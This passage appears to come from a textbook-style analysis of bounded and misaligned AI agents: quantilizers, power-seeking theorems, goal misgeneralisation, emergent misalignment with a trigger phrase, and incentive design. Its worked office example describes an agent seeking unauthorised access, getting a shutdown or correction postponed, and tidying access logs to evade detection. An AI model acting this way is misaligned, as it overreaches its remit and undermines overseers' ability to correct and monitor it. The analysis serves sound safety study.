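The planner chooses the sequence of sub-goals with the highest total. The best set of sub-goals for an environment is the one that gives the highest average total over all the journeys the planner might have to make there, so it tends to include places that are useful for many tasks.

Whether a sub-goal helps depends on how the planner searches. On a small grid, using a halfway point as a sub-goal reduced the work of two systematic search methods. It increased the work for a planner that wandered at random, because that planner would often have reached the goal without passing through the halfway point. Limited computing power creates a need for sub-goals only in an agent that plans.

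Correa and colleagues then tested the model on people. Each participant learned one of 30 networks of eight connected places. The networks were drawn at random from 1,676 suitable ones. Participants made 30 longer journeys and 30 single-step ones. They could see only the connections from their current place, but were shown the full map every four trials. Afterwards they said which place they would pass through, or set as a sub-goal, on each of ten journeys. Of the 952 people who finished, the analysis included only the 806 whose later routes were reasonably efficient.

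The more often participants chose sub-goals, the shorter their routes had been, with a correlation of −0.29. When there were several equally short routes, people had taken one that passed through their stated sub-goal 75.4 per cent of the time, against 70.5 per cent expected by chance. Both effects are modest, and a correlation can't show that setting sub-goals shortened anyone's routes. People also reported their sub-goals minutes after travelling, and the instructions had suggested that sub-goals might help.

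The choice of sub-goals is more informative. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022), in the preprint of the same title, compared how well eight models predicted people's answers. A version of the planning-cost model did better than two rival theories of how people ought to divide tasks. A simple rule, choosing places that lie on many of the shortest routes between other places, did better still. The rule's predictions closely resemble the planning-cost model's, so people may use something like the rule as a shortcut, though applying it exactly would also take a lot of computation.

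In the office example, this suggests that a limited agent with many tasks would pick out the states that many of its plans pass through. Having the data and staying switched on until the work is finished are likely candidates, and they are also the sub-goals the manager worries about. An agent could adopt "make sure there is enough running time" as a standard stage of every job without looking far enough ahead to foresee the technicians. A short planning horizon would then give the manager little protection. The experiment tested only people in tiny mazes, so this goes beyond its results, but splitting a search saves a machine work in the same way.

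### Choosing with errors

Instead of limiting the search, a modeller can let the agent compare its plans imperfectly. The usual formula, known as *Boltzmann* choice, makes better plans more likely without making them certain:

P(a) = exp(β × EU(a)) / Σ exp(β × EU(b)), summed over all available plans b.

The *inverse temperature* β measures how strongly the agent responds to differences in value. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows its choices approach those of a perfect maximiser. In setting C the two plans differ in value by 0.371, so the chance of seeking a postponement is 1/(1 + exp(−0.371β)).

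| β | Takes the extra step in A | Seeks access in B | Seeks postponement in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 57% | 59% |
| 10 | 48% | 94% | 98% |
| 100 | 27% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Noise makes the sub-goal less likely in settings B and C, but in setting A it produces extra steps that serve no purpose. It can also make an agent choose worse acts than a maximiser would. In setting B, a noisy agent at β = 10 tries to take over the administrator's account 14 per cent of the time, even though the ordinary request is available.

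These figures depend on how the modeller lists the plans. If she counts ten wordings of the request to the technicians as ten plans, the agent in C asks 94 per cent of the time at β = 1. If she instead counts ten ways of starting the report as separate plans, it asks 13 per cent of the time. The formula is most useful when she can estimate β from past choices and keeps the same list of plans throughout.

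### Staying close to what people would do

Unlike random errors or a short horizon, Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* distinguishes an ordinary request from an outrageous one. It uses a *reference distribution*, which gives the probability of each act if, say, a human did the job. The quantilizer ranks the acts by expected utility, keeps the best fraction q of the reference distribution, and picks at random from that fraction, in proportion to the reference probabilities. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, presents her proposal as a way to make satisficing precise.

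Suppose a human clerk in setting C would write to the technicians to seek a postponement in 1 per cent of cases and work directly in the rest. With q = 0.1, the best tenth of the distribution consists of that 1 per cent and another 9 per cent in which the clerk works directly. The quantilizer therefore seeks a postponement in 0.01/0.1 = 10 per cent of cases. It might do so less often if some other plan ranked higher, but never more often.

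The same arithmetic distinguishes between acts that serve the objective equally well. In setting B, suppose the clerk would fill in the access form 60% of the time and guess a colleague's password once in 10,000 cases. Even if both acts were equally likely to succeed, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would guess the password at most once in 1,000 cases. The manager doesn't have to list forbidden acts, because the clerk's habits already make them rare.

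The general guarantee follows in two lines. Write H(a) for the reference probability of an act, Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer chooses it, and c(a) for the harm it does, which may be unknown but can't be negative. Keeping only a fraction q and scaling it up to 1 multiplies each act's probability by at most 1/q:

Q(a) ≤ H(a)/q for every act a.

Multiplying by the harm and adding up over all acts gives

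Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ H(a) × c(a).

The quantilizer's expected harm is thus at most 1/q times the clerk's. If the technicians lose five hours to each postponement, the clerk causes an average of 0.05 hours of harm per C day and the quantilizer 0.5 hours. A maximiser causes at least four hours, because it always asks and the technicians agree 80 per cent of the time.

The first two figures are based on every request succeeding. Accounting for refusals lowers them to 0.04 and 0.4 hours, and the second is still ten times the first.

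No other rule with this guarantee achieves more of the objective. If no act's probability may exceed H(a)/q, an agent does best by giving the highest-ranked acts as much probability as the limit allows and working down the ranking, which is what a quantilizer does.

The guarantee depends on the condition that harm can't be negative. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee fails if acts can also do unlimited good that the objective leaves out. Suppose one in 100 of the clerk's acts does 99 units of unstated harm and each of the rest does one unit of unstated good, so the clerk's unstated effects average zero. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that ranks the harmful act first chooses it 10 per cent of the time and causes an average net harm of 9 units.

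Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games, giving each a score that differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, although the aim was to move forward without falling. Agents trained to maximise the given score gamed it in all three games, and the quantilizers did better by the designer's standard. In the hopping game, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than imitating the human demonstrations, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. One of those was a pinball game, the only case in which the theoretical guarantee applied.

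MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.1, a sequence of two acts can be 100 times as likely as under the clerk, and a sequence of ten can be ten billion times as likely. To keep the factor at 10 over twenty steps, each step would need a q of about 0.89, which is close to imitation. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to Markov decision processes by quantilizing whole policies instead of separate steps.

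### Keeping options open without being optimal

When nobody knows the objective, theorems about optimal agents suggest that most objectives favour keeping options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that this tendency doesn't require optimality, as long as the agent's decision rule is *retargetable*, meaning that changing its settings, such as the utilities it takes as input, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

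The rule is retargetable n times over from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one if, whenever it favours the smaller set, n different rearrangements of its settings would each make it favour the larger. Each rearrangement must produce settings the rule could have, and no two may produce the same settings, even when applied to different starting settings. If these conditions hold, then among all the rearrangements of any given settings, at least n times as many make the rule favour the larger set as make it favour the smaller.

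Any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options meets these conditions if the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one and the swaps that match the copies leave the full list of options unchanged. Such rules include Boltzmann choice, picking at random from the options above a threshold, and even choosing the worst option.

The technicians' request to stop shows how much the rule matters. The example again covers all 24 ways of assigning utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 to being off and the three kinds of work.

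| Decision rule | Continuing likelier | Equal | Stopping likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the best outcome | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| Choose the worst outcome | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| Boltzmann choice, β = 1 | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| Boltzmann choice, β = 0.1 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Pick at random among outcomes worth 2 or more | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Take the first outcome worth 1 or more, considering "off" first | 6 | 0 | 18 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1, based on a clerk who stops 99 times in 100 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

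The first five rules fit the theorem. With β = 0.1, the agent is so erratic that it continues 71 per cent of the time even when it values being off most. The last two rules fall outside the theorem because they depend on something besides the utilities. Simon's stopping rule depends on the order of the search, and the quantilizer depends on the reference distribution the clerk supplies. Turner and Tadepalli cover quantilizers only when that distribution makes every option equally likely, which a sensible clerk's would not. In the last row, the agent stops at least 90 per cent of the time whatever it values.

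The earlier problem of how to count outcomes remains, and a manager who knows her agent's objective has better ways to predict its behaviour. But the result shows that an agent need not be a perfect maximiser to tend to keep its options open, which removes one reason for reassurance.

The theorem can also fail to apply because an agent is not capable enough. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. DQN, an early learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room, so changing its rewards could not redirect it to other rooms. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, is much better at exploring, and they expect it to be far more retargetable. They speculate that more capable training methods will generally be easier to redirect and will therefore show the tendency more strongly.

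### When the limits are relaxed

An agent with more computing power can often consider more plans. Suppose the agent in C imagines k things the clerk might do and chooses the best. When k is 1, it seeks a postponement 1 per cent of the time. This rises to 10 per cent when k is 10, 63 per cent when k is 100, and almost 100 per cent when k is 1,000. No act can become more than k times as likely as it was for the clerk, so the quantilizer's guarantee holds with k in place of 1/q. But the guarantee weakens as k grows, and at k = 1,000 it puts no useful limit on an act that the clerk performs once in 100 cases.

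Relaxing the other limits by lengthening the horizon or raising β has a similar effect. A quantilizer goes from asking 10 per cent of the time to always asking when q falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The manager might cause any of these changes by buying a faster model or giving the agent more time to think, without changing its objective or permissions. The agent's record under the old limits would then be a poor guide to what it does next.

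More capacity can also improve an agent's conduct. The planner on a fast machine stops sending pointless requests on A days, and a less noisy agent no longer attempts the takeover in B while the ordinary route is open. Extra capacity makes the agent's behaviour follow its objective more closely, which helps the manager when that objective matches her wishes. In C the two differ, and the agent's limitations were preventing some of the unwanted behaviour that she thought its narrow objective prevented.

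An agent may also loosen its own limits. MIRI worries that an agent that seeks only a good enough result could build a maximiser to get it, since maximising is an effective way to reach one. A quantilizer avoids this as long as handing the job to a maximiser is rare in its reference distribution. If that distribution is based on what human clerks do, the condition becomes harder to meet once clerks routinely pass their work to powerful planning software.

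The limit on computing power is hard to enforce well. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, counts runaway resource consumption among the recurring failures of deployed agents. He argues that operating systems can cap what a program uses but cannot relate that use to the value of the program's goal. A cap set for ordinary days may stop the agent from finishing a hard report, and the natural response is to raise it. If the manager wants the agent's limits to protect her, she has to choose them for that purpose and keep them even when reports go unfinished. A quantilizer with a fixed q and a carefully chosen clerk comes closest to providing such a limit. A short horizon or a slow machine protects her only until somebody extends the horizon or upgrades the machine.

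## Checking whether the objective really stays fixed in a new setting

A new setting or a faster machine can change an agent's conduct while its objective stays the same, but a manager who sees new conduct can't assume that this is what happened. Suppose some data are unavailable one day, and she finds her agent asking for access to the restricted database. Any of three explanations would produce the same request. The agent's objective may be only a correct report, with access as a sub-goal. Training may have made access an objective in itself, because access so often came before a finished report. Or the supplier may have changed the agent's objective in an update last week.

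### Taking away the reason for a sub-goal

To tell them apart, she can change the setting so that access no longer helps with the report but the agent can still ask for it. Setting A is already like this. The agent has all the data, and asking for access lowers its chance of success from 0.95 to 0.94, so an agent that wants only the report writes it without asking. Suppose the agent also assigns a value w to having access, and a request succeeds with probability 0.8. Asking is then worth 0.94 + 0.8w, so the agent asks if w is greater than 0.0125.

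The small delay matters because, without it, an agent with no interest in access could ask without losing anything, so its request would not be evidence of any interest. If asking lowered the chance of success by only 0.001, the test would detect any w above 0.00125.

The manager can also look up what the agent did on A days before the update, and try an A day when requests are so slow that asking lowers the chance of success to 0.75. The table gives the predictions for four agents. The second values a report at 1 and access at 0.1, and the third has valued only access since the update.

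| Agent | A, before the update | B | A, after the update | A, slow request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants only the report | works directly | asks | works directly | works directly |
| Has also valued access since training | asks | asks | asks | works directly |
| Changed by the update to value only access | works directly | asks | asks | asks |
| Wants only the report, but asks out of habit | asks | asks | asks | asks |

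The last row shows the program from the previous section that always sends the standard request. An agent that values access at 0.5 would behave the same on all four days. To tell them apart, the manager could offer access through a new button and stop accepting the old form. The agent that values access should press the button, while the program would keep sending the form. She also has to make sure the agent knows it has all the data, since an agent that wrongly believes some are missing will ask for access too.

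### What behaviour cannot settle

Each new test rules out some explanations, but no number of tests can leave only one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split an agent into a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a *planner* p, which turns what it wants into conduct. If π is the agent's policy, an observer has to find a pair for which

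p(R) = π.

For any policy π and any reward function R, some planner produces π when given R. One such planner ignores R and always produces π.

The agent that asks for access in B may want the report and choose the best way to get it. It could equally want the report to fail and always choose the worst action for achieving that. Reversing both the objective and the planner leaves the agent's behaviour the same in every setting. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching the agent in more settings would not help distinguish these cases.

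Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a general preference for simplicity doesn't justify rejecting the second reading, though most people would reject it as absurdly complicated. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and reversing a pair adds very little to that length. Some of the shortest descriptions are also useless, such as an agent that values nothing and happens to follow π. The result depends on a programming language in which such basic operations are short. They give qualitative arguments for their further claim that a sensible account of human wants and biases is more complex than these useless ones.

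Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which objectives are likely and what counts as roughly rational. These can't come from observation alone. They wrote about inferring human preferences, but the mathematics applies to any agent with a policy. The manager has other evidence. She may know what the supplier trained the agent to do and may have seen it plan well at other tasks. To use that evidence, she still has to assume that if the agent plans well elsewhere, it also plans well here.

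If she only wanted to predict an agent that would never change, she could ignore the problem, because two pairs that give the same policy give the same predictions. The problem matters when the planner improves, because two agents with identical records before an upgrade could behave differently after it. The agent that asks out of habit now has time to work out the best plan, and stops asking on A days. The agent that values access at 0.5 keeps asking, and may find better ways to get access.

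### Keys and chests

Researchers have produced agents that pursue a former sub-goal for its own sake. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play simple video games. In one, a mouse moves through a maze with keys and chests. The agent is rewarded for opening chests but not for collecting keys. Opening a chest uses up a key, so collecting keys is only a sub-goal.

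During training, the agent's mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. There, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and the delay lowered its discounted reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the collected keys displayed in the corner of the screen.

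Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its skills in a new setting but seems to use them for an objective other than the one it was rewarded for. They suggest that the agent learned to pursue keys partly because keys appeared more often than rewards. In the office, an agent trained only on B days could come to value access in the same way, since access is useful on all of them.

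The test works only because the new mazes separate the two objectives. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the same game and calls such levels *distinguishing*. An agent that also values keys behaves much like one that values only chests when there are 3 keys and 10 chests, but it makes long detours to collect keys when there are 10 keys and 3 chests.

Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows how to test two guesses about what an agent has learned. They trained an agent in the game CoinRun on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It might have been heading for the wall or simply moving right, so they made the wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall in all 114 cases where it reached it, which supports the second guess. But the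 part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. Even in this small agent, the part that estimates reward and the part that chooses actions did not share a single learned objective.

They also propose a formal test of whether behaviour is goal-directed. It compares how likely an agent pursuing some objective would be to take a given path with how likely a device following a fixed rule would be to take it. In a small grid, the test put the probability of goal-directedness above 0.99 for a path to the place where the goal used to be, and at about 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck. They note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. To run it, they also had to assume how likely each objective was and how agents pursue objectives, the kind of assumptions Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer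 must supply.

### Whether broad training solves the problem

Thorstad accepts these results but doubts that we can learn much from them about capable systems. He argues that systems misgeneralise less often and less badly as they encounter a wider range of environments, much as people do. A language model trained on text from nearly every field is unlikely to confuse keys with chests. When he asked GPT-4o about hoarding unused keys, it replied that this would be counterproductive because the game rewards opened chests.

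The CoinRun results give him some support. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for the coin. The original levels already had different layouts and obstacles, but that variety hadn't helped. The agent needed levels in which going right didn't also get it the coin. Similarly, a thousand B days with a thousand different clients would not teach the report agent whether access matters in itself.

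Even cases that distinguish between objectives may teach the agent little if mistakes lose little reward. An agent that misses the coin loses the whole reward, but one that asks for needless access on an A day loses only 0.01. If A days make up 2 per cent of training, valuing access lowers the agent's average score by 0.0002, so training would put very little pressure on it to stop valuing access.

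GPT-4o's answer also doesn't show what a model would do after training on such a task, because a model can know the rules of a game without having the objective they reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans with separate learned models of the world and of reward. A better world model makes the agent more competent, but if its reward model is wrong, it pursues the wrong goal more effectively. The paper also reports a conjecture that goal misgeneralisation may explain why InstructGPT gave competent answers to questions about committing crimes, which its developers had not intended. Faulty rewards could also explain this, and we can't tell from the answers alone which explanation is right.

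Thorstad's stronger point is that no known example of goal misgeneralisation comes close to an agent that would disempower humanity, and that many examples involve very simple systems. But the manager is worried about an agent that values access slightly too much, and broad training gives her less assurance about an error that small.

### Objectives that training leaves open

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider what to expect from an agent when we know only that its objective fits its training. They define the *training-compatible goal set* as all the reward functions for which the agent's actions were optimal in every state it visited during training. For the CoinRun agent, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level.

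They then put the agent in a new state where one action shuts it down and the others let it continue. Training never visited this state or any state it can lead to, so rearranging the rewards of those states gives another reward function in the set. Suppose shutdown earns a reward of 50 once, while tidying the archive earns 2 at every step from the next one on. With a discount rate of 0.9, the repeated visits to the archive count as 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 visits, so tidying is worth 20 and the agent shuts down. If the two rewards change places, shutdown is worth 2 and tidying is worth 500, so the agent continues. (All four figures leave out the same initial discount.)

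The swap always works in this direction. If V is the discounted number of visits and V is greater than 1, shutdown can be optimal only when

r(shutdown) ≥ V × r(archive) > r(archive).

After the swap, the agent gets V × r(shutdown) for continuing, which is more than the r(archive) it would get for shutting down. If the agent can reach n such states, the swap works for each, and Turner and Tadepalli's theorem then implies that avoiding shutdown is better under at least n/(n + 1) of the objectives in the set, or at least 3/4 when there are three such states. More distant states count only for patient agents. If a state is two steps away and the agent can then stay there, V is greater than 1 only if the discount rate is above 0.5.

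Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- That goal is a random draw from the training-compatible set.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- Rewards are never negative.
- The discount rate is high.
- The agent can't reach any state it visited in training from the new state.

The result depends heavily on ruling out negative rewards. Suppose shutdown earns −1 once and tidying earns −2 at each of ten steps. Shutdown is then worth −1 and tidying −20, so the agent shuts down. Swapping the two rewards makes shutdown worth −2 and tidying −10, so the agent still shuts down. An agent that gets a negative reward for everything it could do has reason to stop. The model also counts the shutdown reward only once, whereas in Turner and colleagues' model an agent that is off keeps receiving its reward forever.

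The report agent violates the last assumption because delivering a correct report is familiar from training, even though Setting C may be new. The value that delivering a correct report had in training gives the agent a definite reason to postpone the switch-off. The theorem is more relevant to an agent moved to a completely unfamiliar environment.

Assuming a random draw is harder to defend because, like Gallow's condition of independence, it treats similar states as unrelated. Under this assumption, an agent that has stopped when asked in ten thousand offices is no more likely to value stopping in the next one. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, learned a simple pattern, "move right", and carried it into new levels. A simple pattern might be "stop when asked" or "keep working", and counting the compatible objectives doesn't show which one training favours. The theorem shows how much the training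 record leaves undetermined, but its figure of 3/4 is a poor estimate of what a particular agent will do.

### Whether a rational agent keeps its objective

Even if the manager has identified the objective correctly, the objective might change later. Bostrom and Omohundro argued that a rational agent would prevent this. If the report agent's objective changes, nobody will try as hard to deliver the report, so the change is bad by the agent's current standards. Gallow's argument that an agent with random desires is biased towards keeping them supports the same conclusion.

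Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reply that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. They separate *means-rationality*, choosing suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, choosing one's ends for good reasons. Bostrom's thesis relies only on means-rationality. In one of their examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it. Nobody offers her cake on Monday. She abandons the goal that night and declines a slice on Tuesday. They argue that she never fails to take a required means to a goal she has at the time, because she no longer has the goal when the cake is offered.

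This matches what philosophers call the wide-scope view of instrumental rationality, which requires only that an agent's ends, beliefs and intentions fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways for someone who isn't taking a necessary means to become coherent: intend the means, drop the end, or stop believing that the means is necessary. It also notes the objection that these options don't seem equally rational.

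The obvious reply to Southan and colleagues is that Ronya made her mistake on Monday. One reader, in the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, made this point with the example of Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue and will lose that goal overnight unless she presses a button. When she decides not to press it, she still wants a blue wall and knows that she won't get one. Southan and colleagues anticipated this objection, and answer that abandoning a goal can't make an agent fail at it while she still has it, because the failure comes later, when she no longer has the goal. The reader responds that means-rationality is about taking necessary means, whether or not the failure has happened yet, and that keeping the goal is a necessary means to a blue wall. That response seems right for anyone who wants the wall to be blue tomorrow, whatever she wants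 by then.

Much therefore depends on how an agent values the future. Suppose the report agent delivers one report a day for ten days, each with a 0.95 chance of success. Tonight it could switch to an objective that it can fully satisfy by doing nothing, and it would then write no more reports.

| What the agent adds up | Keeps its objective | Switches tonight |
|---|---|---|
| All ten days, judged by its present objective | 9.5 | 0.95 |
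| Each day, judged by the objective it has on that day | 9.5 | 9.95 |
| Today only | 0.95 | 0.95 |

An agent of the first type protects its objective, one of the second type wants to switch, and one of the third type doesn't care. Other readers thought the timing problem applied only to agents that look no further than the present step. Southan replied that the argument doesn't depend on any particular utility function. He agreed that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, and said that the paper doesn't predict what AI systems will do. It claims only that an agent isn't instrumentally irrational just because it gives up a goal.

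The maximiser used for the report agent is of the first type, because its utility function scores outcomes by one fixed standard. The timing problem doesn't change the calculations for that agent. But it shows that an agent's tendency to protect its objective comes from how it values the future, so a modeller can't infer that tendency from competence alone.

Protecting an objective isn't always good for the manager either. An agent that values keys would protect that objective. If her supplier planned to correct the agent's objective that afternoon, and the corrected agent would drop the report, the update would put the report at risk, just as the switch-off did in setting C. With the same probabilities, the agent would gain 0.371 by getting the update postponed.

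### Capable agents as flexible agents

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, challenges the assumption that a capable agent has a single objective. He argues that no agent could examine every plan that might serve a fixed goal in the real world. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, allows some 4 × 10^88 sequences. Living things cope by having many partial values, such as hunger, fear and concern for others, which direct their attention and limit one another. In his view, language models have learned a similar mixture of values from human writing. He argues that they choose each step because it is plausible in context, and that a plan to make paperclips out of people would never seem plausible.

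The chess figure rules out exhaustive search, but an agent can pursue one goal without searching exhaustively. Boundedly rational agents use shortcuts, and chess programs beat the best human players without examining every sequence of moves. Heylighen's point about plausibility is better, but plausibility mainly protects people from outlandish plans. Office workers often ask a technician to come back tomorrow, so a model that imitates them could easily do the same, with or without a utility function.

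The modeller can check whether one set of values fits the agent's choices across settings. If the agent gives up a 0.05 chance of success to get access on days when the manager calls the task urgent, but won't give up 0.01 on other days, no single value for access fits both. She could write an objective that values access differently on urgent days, but if she adds a new term for every exception, the model will fit any behaviour and so make no predictions. Heylighen warns that forcing a system to maximise one measure would make it look for loopholes. How far his description fits an agent may therefore depend on how hard its developers have trained it to score well on a single task.

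### When narrow training changes broad conduct

Another difficulty is that fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can change a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

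A fixed objective in a new setting can't explain this, because the questions were the same and only the model had changed. But it isn't clear that the model had acquired a new objective, since most of its answers remained ordinary. A control experiment suggests that the apparent intention behind the training examples mattered, because the broad change did not appear when the user in those examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up from OpenAI, linked the effect to patterns inside the model that correspond to morally dubious characters. It also reported that further training on a few hundred harmless examples could largely reverse the effect.

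These findings complicate Thorstad's reply, since GPT-4o had already been trained very broadly. They also affect how the manager should test her agent after an update. If the supplier fine-tunes it to write shorter reports, she should check the reports and also repeat the old tests on unrelated tasks, including the A days on which asking for access serves no purpose. She may still miss a change that appears only in certain requests. Betley and colleagues trained another version to write insecure code only when the request contained a particular phrase, and its answers to unrelated questions turned hostile only when that phrase was present.

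## Adding a principal who can reward but cannot see everything

Even if the manager concludes from her tests that the agent's objective is not changing, she still has to influence what it does. Employers mostly do this by rewarding results, and much of principal-agent theory studies how well that works. A model of this must specify the principal's payoff, the agent's payoff, what the principal can observe, and how the reward depends on what she observes.

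### Rewarding success

Suppose the manager gains 1 when a correct report arrives by five o'clock and loses 0.5 whenever the agent acts outside its remit. Acting outside its remit means seeking access to the restricted database in setting B and asking the technicians to postpone their visit in setting C. She loses the 0.5 even if the attempt fails, because it still annoys the other department.

The agent gets a reward of 1 or nothing, and its final objective is now the reward instead of the report. The manager sees only whether a correct report has arrived and gives the reward if it has. The reward is a score in the software, so she loses nothing by giving it.

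| Setting | What the agent does | Agent's expected reward | Manager's payoff | Her payoff if the agent worked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | works directly | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| B | seeks access | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| C | seeks a postponement | 0.846 | 0.346 | 0.475 |

Changing the size of the reward doesn't help. If she gives r₁ for success and r₀ for failure, the agent in B gains 0.27 × (r₁ − r₀) by seeking access, which is positive whenever success earns more than failure. If both earn the same, the agent gains nothing by seeking access, but also nothing by writing the report.

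She also learns little from the report about what the agent did. If she initially thought the agent was equally likely to have sought access or worked directly, a correct report would raise her estimate of the probability that it sought access to only 59 per cent (0.87/(0.87 + 0.60)). And she can hardly punish the agent for a correct report, since that is what she asked for.

In the textbook case, the hidden action is a lack of effort. Suppose a human contractor can raise the chance of a correct report from 0.60 to 0.95 by working carefully, and that he would want at least 0.07 for the trouble. A manager who could watch him would pay 0.07. One who sees only the report has to offer a bonus w for success that makes care worth his while:

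0.95w − 0.07 ≥ 0.60w, so w ≥ 0.20.

His expected bonus is then 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19, which is 0.12 more than he would have accepted if she could watch him. This 0.12 is an *agency rent*, the amount an agent gains beyond the least it would accept because the principal cannot see everything it knows or does. The manager is still better off, with 0.95 − 0.19 = 0.76 instead of 0.60.

The bonus works on the contractor because the carelessness he might hide makes success less likely, but the same bonus encourages what the report agent hides, because that makes success more likely.

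### Catching the agent

The manager could check the office records and withhold the reward if she finds an act outside the remit. If she detects such an act with probability d, seeking access in B is worth (1 − d) × 0.87 to the agent. Working directly is better when

d > 1 − 0.60/0.87 = 0.31.

In C the same calculation gives 1 − 0.475/0.846 = 0.44. Suppose she checks often enough to catch 35 per cent of breaches. On a B day, working directly is worth 0.60 to the agent and seeking access 0.566, so it works directly. On a C day, seeking a postponement is worth 0.55 and working directly 0.475, so it writes to the technicians. The agent might have behaved well on B days for months before this happens.

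The required rate rises as the agent's expected reward from honest work falls, because the agent then has less to lose. On the afternoon when the data are out of reach and the technicians are coming, working directly is worth 0.30 and making both requests is worth 0.774. A check that uncovers either both requests or neither would have to succeed more than 61 per cent of the time to deter the agent. Mistaken accusations also weaken deterrence. If the check wrongly accuses an honest agent one time in ten, the value of working directly in B falls to 0.54, and the required rate rises from 31 to 38 per cent.

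A heavier penalty can make up for infrequent checks. If the chance of detection is 35 per cent, the agent in C works directly when being caught also lowers its score by more than 0.214. A developer can make a negative reward as large as she likes, whereas an employee may not have the money to pay a fine.

Checks can also create a new sub-goal. Suppose the agent in B can tidy the access log, which halves the chance of detection to 17.5 per cent, but the time this takes lowers its chance of success to 0.82. Seeking access and hiding it is then worth 0.825 × 0.82 = 0.68, more than working directly. The agent had no reason to tidy the log before the manager started checking.

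This assumes that the agent wants the reward. An agent whose final objective is the report itself would seek access in B even if it were certain to lose the reward. Withholding rewards during training could still change what such an agent values, but threatening to withhold them after training would not deter it.

### Work that nobody measures

The manager's loss of 0.5 stands for things that her reward doesn't measure, such as another department's goodwill. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed cases where an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them. A strong reward for a measured task draws effort away from the others, because an agent who spends time on them gives up some of that reward. The principal may therefore do better by offering a weaker reward.

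Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, retell Holmström and Milgrom's example of a teacher. Creative problem-solving is harder to measure than test scores, so a school may get better teaching from a fixed salary than from pay linked to scores. In another example they cite, a garage pays its mechanics for each completed repair, and the mechanics falsely tell customers they need repairs.

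A constructed example shows how the distortion grows. The report agent spends a fraction x of an hour on the report and the rest checking with the people its work affects. The manager's payoff is √x + √(1 − x), so she prefers an equal split. She can reward only the report, which earns the agent b√x. Training has also left the agent with a mild concern for the checking, worth 0.2√(1 − x). The agent maximises the sum of its reward and this concern, so x/(1 − x) = (b/0.2)².

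| Strength of reward b | Minutes on the report | Minutes checking | Manager's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 30 | 30 | 1.41 |
| 0.4 | 48 | 12 | 1.34 |
| 1.0 | 58 | 2 | 1.18 |

The best reward is just strong enough to balance the agent's existing concern for other people. Strong rewards may also make an employee work harder overall, a benefit the example leaves out. This matters less for a program that doesn't tire, although its developer needs some reward to train it.

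Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI designers often mistake several tasks for one. Someone who wants a robot to fetch coffee also wants it not to hurt anyone in the break room. A designer can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but cannot easily reward it for helping traffic flow. She may have to weaken the reward for speed so that a less reliable reward for considerate driving has any effect.

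### Gaps in the contract

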